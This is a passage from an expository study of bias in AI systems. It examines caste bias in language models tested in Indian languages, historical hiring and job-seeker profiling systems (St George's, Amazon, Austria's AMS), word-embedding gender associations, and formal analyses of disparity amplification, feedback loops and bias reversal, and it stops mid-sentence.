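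The language of the test also matters. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test about groups in the state of Goa, found that five models preferred stereotypical caste sentences in English 53.5% to 67.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. In Konkani, the local language, three of the models scored between 43.6% and 51.5%. One possible reason for the lower scores is that the models have not learned Konkani's own caste words, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin.

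*Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for six small or old open-weight models, with significantly less bias in English than in five Indian languages or mixtures. But the average scores, which cover religion, region and other subjects as well as caste, are close together, and the English score (1.40) is higher than those for Marathi, Tamil and the Hindi-English mixture. It is too early to conclude that models are generally more or less prejudiced in Indian languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which includes some questions on caste, states that its results do not support calling any model fair or unfair in a particular language.

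### True associations and invented ones

In a 2026 essay, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate describes an informal test of Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three gave surnames associated with dominant castes, such as Sharma. For someone doing manual scavenging, the clearing of human waste by hand, Grok gave "Ramesh Valmiki", a name associated with a Dalit community, while Gemini and Claude gave names with weaker ties to one. The essay does not report the model versions or the number of prompts, so its results are more useful as examples than as a measure of how often models make these associations.

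These two answers raise different problems. India has outlawed manual scavenging, but it continues, and Dalits do nearly all of it. In 2021, the government told parliament that 97% of the manual scavengers whose caste it had recorded (42,594 of 43,797) belonged to Scheduled Castes. Grok's answer is therefore accurate. It is a clear example of historical bias if the application is a children's story or a career guide, because the people who drafted the constitution wanted to end the arrangement that makes it accurate. A journalist would still need the accurate answer, as with image searches for chief executives.

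No comparable record shows that the most intelligent engineers are named Sharma. At best, the model has learned that dominant-caste names appear often in text about engineers, perhaps because those castes had better access to engineering colleges and more chances to be written about. Employment figures can show that a group is more common among engineers, but not that its members are more intelligent.

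In the Center's test, some models also removed the word "Dalit" when rewriting professional biographies. Gemini deleted it from the introduction of "a Dalit researcher" but kept the surname. Dalit is a name that people chose for themselves, often as a political statement, so a model trained to avoid mentioning caste can itself cause representational harm by removing it, even if many people would call the removal polite.

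### Do models copy India's proportions?

A model might reproduce a group's real-world share or exaggerate it. Seth and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 Turbo for 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half the prompts asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. They identified the castes by hand and compared how often each appeared with its share of the state's population.

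When a simple request was repeated 100 times, the model's stories heavily over-represented General castes. In birth stories, their share exceeded their share of the population by 54 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and by 34 in Odisha, the state with the smallest gap. In death stories, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh.

The researchers then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This changed the mix erratically. When asked for another birth story, the model underrepresented General castes in Rajasthan and Odisha and still overrepresented them in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. As the stories became more varied, they also contained more invented names and vague labels. In Odisha, 18.2% of the stories contained caste names that the researchers could not find anywhere, and stories about tribal people often called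 them "tribal" without naming a tribe.

Seth and colleagues attribute their population figures to the 2011 census. That census counted Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes but not Other Backward Classes, so the split between Other Backward Classes and General castes must come from another estimate. An error of a few points in the population figures would not explain a gap of 54 points, but it could affect the smaller gaps.

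It is harder to tell whether the model exaggerated its training data. Seth and colleagues suspect a winner-take-all effect, in which a group with a small lead in the data gets nearly all the stories. Suppose 40% of the wedding stories in the training data are about one caste and 10% are about each of six others. A model that always chose the most common caste would write about the first one every time, while a model that chose in proportion to the data would do so in 40% of stories.

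The study's best evidence that GPT-4 Turbo exaggerated the imbalances in its training data is about religion. Muslims are 14% of India's population and there is plenty of text about them online, yet they hardly appeared in the model's stories. But nobody outside OpenAI knows the proportions in the training data, and Indian text in English may contain far more about dominant castes than their share of the population would suggest. The study shows that the model exaggerated the dominance of General castes compared with the population, but it is only plausible, not proven, that the model exaggerated their dominance compared with its data.

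The wedding stories departed from Indian life in the other direction. Marriages between the broad caste categories were much more common in the stories than in reality. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model chose the bride's and groom's castes separately. If group *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the population, independent choices produce mixed couples at a rate of

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

With three groups of 30%, 50% and 20%, that would be 62% of couples. The rates in the stories broadly fit this explanation. The result seems to come from the model's failure to represent how caste works. That failure would also make the model a poor guide to Indian family life, even for readers who might welcome the result because they want caste to matter less in marriage.

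### From a stereotype to a refused loan

None of these tests shows that a deployed system denied anyone a job or a loan because of caste. The models answered invented questions, often with a forced choice, whereas a company screening applications would normally give a model much more information. Vedula and colleagues found that stereotypes had little effect when the text contained the answer, so a detailed CV might also reduce their influence. But hiring often involves close decisions between similar candidates, where a model has little else on which to base its choice.

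Some harm has already occurred in ordinary use. Christopher's investigation begins with Dhiraj Singha, a Dalit sociologist who asked ChatGPT to improve the English in a fellowship application and found that it had changed his surname to Sharma. There is no evidence that the change affected the outcome, but it was still a representational harm because it implied that a higher-caste name belonged on an academic application in place of his own.

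Newer tests more closely resemble real tasks. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) describes a benchmark by Kriti Mahajan, released in October 2026, in which GPT-4o gave financial advice to invented Indians and estimated their wealth before and after following it. Of its 31,734 responses, 7,020 were to prompts that combined gender with caste. Such a test can show whether advice gets worse when only the caste label changes. But GPT-4o was an old model by then, as were most of the others in these studies. Their scores may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, which could do better or worse, since GPT-5 refused fewer caste prompts than the model before it.

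### The missing column

An auditor has to know people's castes to find out whether a deployed system treats castes differently. If a lender approves 60% of General-caste applicants and 40% of Dalit applicants but doesn't record caste, an auditor won't find the 20-point gap in its files. The lender can truthfully say that it never used caste and has no evidence of unequal treatment.

An auditor could guess caste from surnames, but wrong guesses would make the gap in loan approval rates look smaller. Suppose lenders approve 60% of General caste applicants and 40% of Dalit applicants. Suppose also that the two groups are the same size, the guesses are right 80% of the time in each, and the mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan. The approval rate would be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% among people classified as General caste and 44% among those classified as Dalit. The audit would find a gap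 of 12 percentage points instead of 20.

Asking applicants directly would give better data, but many Dalits have good reason to hide their caste from a bank or an employer. It might be safer for an independent body to hold the answers and use them only for audits. India has no binding requirement to audit AI systems by caste, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate.

The national figures are also incomplete. India last published a full count of castes from its 1931 census, which listed 4,147. A separate survey in 2011 asked people to state their caste and collected more than 4.6 million different answers, including spelling variants, subcastes and clan names. The government never released the full caste results.

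The next census, whose main count is planned for early 2027, will record everyone's caste. Nair (2026), in *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*, reported in September that the government had decided to make the question open-ended. A member of a government panel on Other Backward Classes warned that this could again produce unusable data, because census officials have no legal authority to merge different entries afterwards. If the count succeeds, researchers will be able to compare a model's stories with much better population figures, but auditing a bank will still require its applicants' castes.

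## Gender: hiring records, job markets and descriptions of occupations

Most official records state a person's sex, and statistical offices publish the share of women in each occupation. Unlike with caste in India, researchers can therefore often check whether a model's training data match the world, understate women's abilities or exaggerate how much women and men differ. Historical bias can be the whole problem only if the data match the world.

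Models that deal with jobs have learned from past decisions about applicants, from records of who found work, and from text and pictures of people in different occupations. Whether the bias in these data is historical differs among the three kinds.

### A program built to copy its selectors

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed about a quarter of the applicants. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to choose whom to interview. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes the program's history. Franglen analysed how the school's selectors chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with theirs. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

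This was machine learning done by hand, with features taken from the standard university application form and the selection panel's grade as the label. The form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and people from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic records.

Two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program in December 1986 to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced Britain's race discrimination law. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that when Franglen learned a colleague had found out, he said, "It used to be worse". The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It estimated that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because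 of their sex or origin. If the school interviewed 500 of the 2,000, those 60 applicants are equivalent to 12% of the interviews. The estimate combines sex and race, so it does not show how many women lost an interview because they were women. According to a minister's answer in Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), the school accepted that the allegations were proven, revised its procedures and offered places to three people it had rejected.

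According to the editorial, the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. Like the appraisers' grades for American neighbourhoods, the panel's grades accurately recorded its decisions but were a poor measure of merit. They underrated women and minority applicants for reasons unrelated to academic work, so this was mainly measurement bias. Franglen could not have found the problem by comparing the program's results with the panel's.

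The editorial also suggests, however, that selectors may have discriminated against women partly because they worried about women doctors taking time off for their families. That concern could have led to historical bias if the school had instead trained a program on accurate records of how many years its graduates worked full time. If women did work fewer years, the program would have given them lower scores, and better records would not have changed that. The editorial proposes providing crèches, which would change the working patterns that such records describe.

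St George's was probably not the worst school. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, although these figures mean little without data on who applied. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form. Nobody could check for racial discrimination without first recording applicants' racial origin, and the same is true of caste in Indian banks.

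### What is known about Amazon's tool

The cause of bias is much harder to identify in a more famous hiring system, built at Amazon. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that gave job applicants one to five stars. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical staff were not gender-neutral.

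Amazon had trained the programs on résumés it received over ten years, most of them from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the programs neutral to those terms but could not be sure they would not discriminate in other ways. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a syndicated version of the story, adds that the technology was also returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down.

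The penalty is often attributed to most of the résumés having come from men, but that explanation is incomplete. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply for jobs and the company hires 10% of each. Marking women down would not help a model predict who was hired, because being a woman made no difference to the outcome. It would help if the company had hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women. It would also help if the model's task was to find résumés that resembled earlier ones, since few of those would mention a women's club.

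Reuters did not report which label Amazon used, and Amazon published no technical account, error rates or number of women affected. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Reuters' sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations without relying solely on them. The penalty could reflect managers who underrated women, women's unequal chances to gain technical experience, or both. The case shows that a model can pick up a penalty for women from hiring data, but it is a poor textbook example of historical bias because nobody outside Amazon can say where the penalty came from.

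### Austria's model of who finds work

Austria's public employment service, AMS, commissioned a model to sort unemployed people by their chances of finding work. The model was trained on what happened to people after they lost their jobs rather than on anyone's opinion of them. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes two estimates, a short-term chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months and a long-term chance of at least 180 days within two years. The model puts people with a short-term chance above 66% in the high group, people with a long-term chance below 25% in the low group, and everyone else in the middle group.

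The short-term chance at the start of unemployment is

1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where *z* starts at 0.10 and changes with each characteristic a person has. These are some of the published coefficients.

| Characteristic | Change in *z* |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Worked less than 75% of the previous four years | −0.74 |
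| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 |

The starting value is for an Austrian man under 30 with only compulsory schooling, a steady record of work in services, good health and a favourable local job market. His chance is 52%, and it stays at 52% if he has care duties. An otherwise identical woman has a *z* of −0.04 and a chance of 49%, which falls to 45% if she has care duties. In *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's equal-treatment ombud, AMS defended this difference on the grounds that its analysis had found that care duties affected women's chances of finding work but not men's.

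Work history matters more than either of the two coefficients for women. If the woman with care duties has also worked less than 75% of the previous four years, her chance falls to 28%. A man with the same work history and no other disadvantage has a 35% chance. Deleting the two coefficients would therefore still leave a mother who had taken a long break well below 52%.

The label in this model is much better than the one at St George's, because days of employment come from social insurance records and are very close to what the service wanted to predict. AMS reported that the model's predictions were correct for at least 80% of the people in the high group and 85% of those in the low group. These figures combine men and women, so they don't show whether the model was equally accurate for both.

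Accurate data on who finds work do not show who is able to work. If an employer turns down a capable woman because she has small children, the records correctly show that she did not get the job. The −0.14 coefficient does not measure discrimination either, because the model divides occupations into only production and services, so the coefficient might partly reflect differences between, say, shop work and computing. But more precise occupational categories would probably not remove the effect of scarce childcare or of employers' reluctance to hire mothers. Of the hiring cases, this one is the closest to an example of historical bias alone.

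### Does an accurate score justify less help?

The service's main defence was that its forecasts matched people's real chances as closely as possible. This has some merit, because an employment service that pretended women had the same chances as men would have trouble identifying which women needed help.

Critics reply that a score's accuracy does not settle how it should be used. If employers treat women worse, a public service that gives less support to people with poor prospects adds to women's disadvantage. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) connects the system to austerity politics, since its purpose was to make counselling more efficient and labour market programmes more effective. AlgorithmWatch's *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* describes the low-scoring group as people deemed unemployable,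 who would get less help.

The likely effect on women is less clear than this criticism suggests. The published coefficients are for the short-term estimate, which determined only who entered the high group, the one due to get the least counselling. A deduction of 0.14 would lower a 68% chance to 65%, moving a woman into the middle group, where she would get more counselling. Whether she fell into the low group depended on the separate long-term estimate. According to AMS, women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in the other two, especially the high one. Among people already unemployed for a long time, being a woman raised the score.

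The service also disputed that the low group would get less help, since it planned to offer them external counselling at least twice as intensive as its own. But it accepted that a low score might exclude someone from particular kinds of support, and that this could amount to indirect unequal treatment. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the low group could use 90–95% of support measures but not expensive specialist training. The critics' case is therefore strongest for individual women in that group who could have benefited from the training, and weaker as a claim that the system would have reduced support for women in general, particularly since the service planned to keep its special programmes for them.

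Simulations suggest that reserving support for people at medium risk of long-term unemployment could widen the gap between men and women under some conditions. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) describes an invented employment service in which women are more likely to have care duties, which raise the risk of long-term unemployment. The service at first gives places on a programme to a random 40% of people. When it instead reserves places for people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk, the gender gap in re-employment grows to 17 percentage points. A policy modelled on the one in Flanders, where the employment service prioritises people at higher risk, narrows the gap. Neither policy has much effect on the total number of people who find work.

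This result depends on how many women are too high-risk to qualify. In Austria, women were under-represented in the low group, so the gap might not have grown there. The simulation is more useful as a warning to other countries than as an estimate of what would have happened in Austria.

Another problem with the service's claim to efficiency is that the model estimates a person's chance of finding work, but not how much training would improve it. Suppose a course raises one person's chance from 50% to 55% and another's from 20% to 35%. The second person gains three times as much, yet a policy that favours the middle group would give the place to the first. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (2024) later tested the efficiency claims for an Austrian-style policy in a simulation, and the results did not support them.

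Austria's data protection authority banned the employment service's system in August 2020, before its planned nationwide introduction. After several appeals, the Federal Administrative Court ruled in the service's favour on 1 September 2025, as Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports. The court decided the case under European data protection law, which restricts decisions made entirely by machine, and Austria's courts never settled the argument about gender. The court found that advisers interviewed each person and had real authority to overrule the score. In an earlier comparison by the service, advisers agreed with the model in three out of four cases and were slightly more pessimistic overall.

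The authority could still file an extraordinary appeal, but the ruling came too late to save the system. The service had deleted all the data in 2020 and lost nearly all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

### How text turns into geometry

Models can also learn about women's work from text that was not written to record employment. Researchers first measured this on a large scale with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words' meanings. An embedding program starts from which words tend to appear near each other. For example, a small collection of text might give these counts.

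| Word | Times near "her" | Times near "his" |
|---|---|---|
| she | 9 | 1 |
| he | 1 | 9 |
| nurse | 8 | 2 |
| engineer | 2 | 8 |

Each row can be drawn as an arrow on a graph, so "nurse" points to (8, 2). Words that appear in similar company point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows **u** and **v**:

cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|)

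The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is 0.99 between "nurse" and "she" and 0.35 between "nurse" and "he". Subtracting the second figure from the first gives "nurse" a gender score of 0.64 towards women. By the same calculation, "engineer" scores 0.64 towards men. Real embeddings draw on billions of words and compress the information about each word's neighbours into a few hundred numbers, but the gender score works in much the same way.

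Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, calculated a score like this for 50 occupations, using embeddings learned from a huge collection of web pages. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. Those statistics were not used in training, so the embeddings' fairly good ranking of occupations by their share of women came from the way people write.

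*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison over time by matching separate embeddings for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s with census figures on occupations. As women entered more occupations, the language about those occupations became less strongly associated with men. In embeddings learned from recent news articles, the share of women in an occupation accounted for about half of the variation in how strongly the occupation was associated with women or men.

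These studies are good evidence that text contains real information about who does which jobs. But the correlations they report can't establish whether text exaggerates the differences it records, so they don't show that embeddings simply mirror the job market, although they are often taken to. Suppose women hold 30%, 50% and 70% of the posts in three occupations, and a collection of text portrays them as holding 10%, 50% and 90%. The correlation is 1, although the text doubles every departure from an equal split. A gender score also has no natural unit to compare with a percentage.

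### Women's ages online

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, used age to test whether media exaggerate, because researchers can measure it in the same units online and in life. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, so if pictures of workers show younger women and older men, they do not just reflect who has a job.

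The researchers examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men on all five. For celebrities, the researchers could calculate true ages from their dates of birth and the dates of the photographs, so make-up and flattering lighting could not explain the difference. Female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones on IMDb, a film and television database, and about 5.4 years younger in a collection of Google images.

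For ordinary occupations, Guilbeault and colleagues compared Google's images with the census. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but the images reversed this gap, showing men as older. The comparison is fairly coarse because the census figures gave age by sex only for whole industries, and people judged the ages in the images by eye. Still, errors in judging age could produce this result only if they affected women and men differently.

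Historical bias can't explain all of this, since accurate and representative photographs of American workers would not show the same gap. The celebrity pictures, however, record people's true ages, and the film industry may well prefer younger women, so even a perfect record of famous actors could show a large gap. That would be historical bias in a casting tool, but treating the same pictures as evidence about women in general would be a sampling mistake.

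The pictures can also change what people believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for images of occupations and others searched for unrelated things such as apples. All then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Those in the first group who had picked an image of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than the second group's, and those who had picked an image of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher.

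### From online text to résumés

Language models show a similar association between women and youth. In GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, terms for people and occupations that were more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models gave similar results. As with the earlier embeddings, the size of this correlation does not measure how far the model departs from the facts.

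Guilbeault and colleagues therefore also tested whether a name's gender affects the résumés a chatbot writes. In June 2024, they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half with women's names and half with men's. They chose names similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. For the same occupation, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

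The census figures make the difference in age hard to defend as accurate. But part of the 0.9-year difference in experience could be a true average, because many women take time out of paid work to care for children and so may have less experience than men of the same age. The census comparison of ages does not test this. Even a true average would be a bad guide for writing one woman's résumé, which would be wrong if the chatbot left out a year that she worked.

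The researchers then had ChatGPT rate the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave higher scores to older applicants, and age helped men more than women. The extra benefit for men was only about 0.04 points per year of age, or 0.8 points between the ages of 30 and 50. Such a small difference would matter mainly when an employer ranks many similar candidates. Young women, however, scored higher than young men, and in other résumé tests language models have favoured women overall.

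## How models reproduce, strengthen or reverse the pattern

A model can preserve, widen or reverse a difference between groups in its training data. Some language models, for example, score women's résumés higher than men's, although they learned from text that reflects a long history of discrimination against women. Knowing where training data came from is therefore not enough to predict what a model will do with them.

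### Deleting the protected attribute

The invented employer hires 60% of group A and 30% of group B, although its model never uses group membership. A certificate means the same thing in both groups, so adding group membership to the model would not change the scores, and removing it from a model that included it would not narrow the gap.

Deleting the group column can help when a model would otherwise use group membership directly. Suppose again that prejudiced managers fail to credit a quarter of the people in B who do well. The records then show success for 80% of A's certificate holders but only 60% of B's. A model trained with the group column gives those percentages as scores, and an employer with a cut-off of 70% hires nobody from B. Without the column, the model gives all 900 holders a score of 73%, and the employer hires them all. But if the records include addresses, and everyone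 in B lives in one district, the model can give holders from that district 60%, and the employer again hires nobody from B.

Language models can find such clues in ordinary prose. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine open-weight models 620 de-identified résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. All listed English as the only language, and all but 20 described activities and interests that pointed to one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the clue was explicit, but when it was faint their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender remained easy to recover from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and a switch to gender-neutral words. Ethnicity was much harder to recover.

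A model that can infer someone's background may still not use it. When Chen and Xiao had the models score the same résumés for a job, minority candidates' scores differed from Anglo candidates' by less than 0.13 points out of 100. But most of the models shortlisted everyone, so the test provides little evidence about closer decisions.

### How a cut-off widens a gap

The employer's model gives an average score of 64% in A and 52% in B, so the scores reproduce the 12-point difference in outcomes. The rest of the difference between A and B comes from the cut-off, which makes a certificate decisive even though having one doesn't settle whether a person will do well.

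Since the groups differ only in how many people hold certificates, the two gaps are easy to compare:

gap in outcomes = (0.6 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.12

gap in hiring = (0.6 − 0.3) × (1 − 0) = 0.30

The cut-off makes the gap 2.5 times as wide. With a less informative certificate, it would widen the gap by a larger factor. If 55% of holders and 45% of non-holders did well, outcomes would differ by only 3 points, but the employer would still hire 60% of A and 30% of B. In the original example, an employer that could tell exactly who would do well would hire 64% of A and 52% of B. Better information about each applicant can therefore remove the 18 points that the cut-off adds, but not the 12-point difference in outcomes.

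Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give a general definition of this widening, which they call disparity amplification. Let *Ŷ* be a model's yes-or-no decision, *Z* the group and *Y*′ the true outcome. The model amplifies a disparity if

|P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Z* = 0) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Z* = 1)| > |P(*Y*′ = 1 | *Z* = 0) − P(*Y*′ = 1 | *Z* = 1)|

The left side is 30 points for the employer. The right side depends on one's worldview about the records. Yeom and Tschantz add a range of hybrid worldviews between "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal". In these hybrids, a fraction *α* of the recorded difference is real.

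| Worldview | True difference | Excess in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| What you see is what you get | 12 points | 18 points |
| Hybrid, with *α* = ½ | 6 points | 24 points |
| We're all equal | 0 points | 30 points |

An employer that hired 64% of A and 52% of B would not amplify a disparity under the first worldview but would under the other two. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the records and still disagree about whether the model amplifies a disparity.

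The choice of worldview also affects which statistical test of fairness makes sense. The employer's model passes a common test called predictive parity, because the people it hires do well equally often in both groups, and so would the people it rejects. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model can pass this test even when the selection rates of the two groups differ by nearly 100 percentage points. A stricter test, equalized odds, requires a model to select the same share of each group's members who would do well, and the same share of those who wouldn't. If the records are accurate, passing this test rules out amplification. The employer's model fails it because the model rejects people who would do well more often in B than in A.

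Selecting both groups at equal rates rules out amplification under any worldview, but makes the model somewhat less accurate if the groups really differ. If the true rates differ by 12 points, even a model with perfect information can be right about at most 94% of people under this constraint, averaged over the two groups.

A model can also be very unfair without amplifying anything. Suppose half of each group would do well, and a model is right about everyone in group A and wrong about everyone in group B. It selects half of each group, so there is no gap in selection rates. Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge this limit, and treat amplification as a reason to investigate a model rather than a full definition of discrimination.

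### When decisions create the next records

A cut-off widens a gap once. If the results of decisions become new training data, the gap can persist or keep growing. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this with an urn of coloured balls. Imagine one police officer and two districts, North and South. Each red ball stands for a crime recorded in North and each black ball for one recorded in South. Every day has three steps:

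1. The officer draws a ball at random and patrols the district of that colour.
2. The officer puts the ball back.
3. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

The model assumes, generously, that patrols find crime at its true rate in both districts. But the district that patrols don't visit on a given day produces no records that day.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value rather than at half. That value follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each color at the start, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 600 red and 300 black, the share stays close to two-thirds. So if police once recorded twice as many crimes in North only because they patrolled it twice as often, North would go on getting about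 two-thirds of the patrols.

Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in North and 11% of the time in South. With *n* red balls and *s* black ones, the chance that the next new ball is black is

11*s* / (10*n* + 11*s*)

With 50 balls of each colour, the chance that the next ball added is black is 52.4%. That is also South's share of all crime, and so the share of patrols it ought to get. But each added black ball makes another patrol of South more likely. When 90% of the balls are black, the chance that the next one added is black is 90.8%. Because this chance always exceeds the current share of black balls, that share tends towards 100%.

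This limit can take a very long time to reach. With 50 balls of each colour at the start, the formula implies that police would have to record more than a trillion crimes before South's share reached 90%. For districts this similar, the more realistic worry is the lasting effect of the first records.

The drift is much faster when districts differ more in crime and the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. The first district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 days. Adding crimes reported by residents, which reach the police regardless of where they patrol, reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The urn model leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevented crime, they would find less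 of it in the district they visited most, and the feedback loop would weaken.

The invented employer's records have a similar gap. The employer hires only certificate holders, so it stops learning how well anyone else would do. If better teaching raised the share of B's non-holders who would do well from 40% to 60%, the employer would have no way to find out.

### When past discrimination raises a group's scores

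Missing records can also favour a disadvantaged group. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, test the common claim that a model trained on biased decisions will repeat the bias. They show that some conditions produce what they call bias reversal, where the more decision-makers discriminated against a group, the more favourable the model's predictions about that group become.

Suppose applicants from groups A and B have identical CVs, and interviews show that a third of each group has a 90% chance of doing well in the job, a third has a 60% chance, and a third has a 30% chance. Nobody records the interviews. Managers hire applicants from A whose chance is at least 50%, but because of prejudice they require at least 80% from B. So they hire two-thirds of A, who do well 75% of the time, and one-third of B, who do well 90% of the time. What a model learns from this depends on the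 label it is trained to predict and whose records it is trained on.

| Label | Records used | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did well | People hired | 75% | 90% |
| Was hired | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Was hired and did well | All applicants | 50% | 30% |

Only the first model favours B. The second imitates the managers, as the program at St George's imitated the selection panel. The third treats everyone the managers turned down as a failure, so it also reproduces their prejudice.

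The reason for the reversal is fairly simple. Let *μ* be the average chance of doing well among people with a given CV, *U* the amount that the interview adds or subtracts, and *t* the managers' bar. The first model's prediction is

*μ* + E[*U* | *μ* + *U* ≥ *t*]

A higher bar cannot lower the last term, because it excludes the weakest of the people who would otherwise have been hired. The predictions favour B, but 60% of applicants with this CV would do well in each group, so the model overestimates the rate by 15 percentage points for A and 30 for B.

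Bias reversal depends on several assumptions. The data must contain outcomes only for the people selected, and the decision-makers must have used informative facts that the data lack. They must also have discriminated by setting a different bar for each group, and the records of outcomes must be fair. If the managers credit only three-quarters of B's successes, for example, B's score falls from 90% to 67.5%, below A's. Results might also differ if managers held false stereotypes or judged one group less carefully. Finally, the model's data must identify people's groups or allow them to be inferred. Without that information, the model in the example would give everyone 80%. Rambachan and Roth show that when the features only partly reveal group, the effect on the gap between groups can be in either direction.

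The theorem compares more discrimination with less, so it does not guarantee that the group ends up ahead. It also compares only people with the same features. If schools kept many members of B from getting certificates, a higher hiring bar for B could raise the scores of members with certificates, but 70% of B would still have none, so bias reversal can offset prejudice in hiring and still leave the historical bias in place.

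Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with records of New York police searches from 2008 to 2013. Discrimination here means a lower bar for searching Black people, so police search more Black people who are carrying nothing, and a model trained on whether searches find contraband learns to rate Black people as less risky. The researchers used a statistical model to mark half the searches as if they had never happened, and varied the bar for Black people across versions of the data. As simulated discrimination increased, fewer Black people fell in the riskier half when the label was whether a search found contraband, but more did when the label was the search itself. Because the variation in discrimination was simulated, this is evidence that the mechanism can work with realistic data, not that any police model has worked this way.

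Employers may not benefit from reversal, either. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022), a theoretical follow-up, found that when the original decision-maker was prejudiced enough, a firm earned higher average profits over time with the algorithm that passed the prejudice on.

### From associations in text to a model's answers

*Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* reports that, in ordinary text, words for women occur near words about family more often than words for men do, and near words about science and mathematics less often. These patterns resemble the associations that psychologists find in people.

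Gender associations in text predict some features of a model's answers better than others. Earlier studies of word embeddings found that these associations can be used to rank occupations by their share of women fairly well, but the ranking doesn't show how many women a chatbot will write about. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had models write stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five, a much stronger tilt towards women than in US labour statistics. There is little direct evidence comparing a leading model's answers with its own training text, partly because developers keep that text secret.

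Stereotypes can affect a model's answers even when it has relevant facts about a person. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), a model had to identify people's occupations from their biographies. When researchers changed only the first name, the model tended to misclassify pastors with very feminine names and dietitians with masculine ones.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, tested whether models that pass ordinary bias tests still make biased associations. PNAS published the work in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. On one of the ordinary tests, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information 98% of the time.

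The new test asks a model to pair each word in a list with one of two groups. For gender and science, the score is

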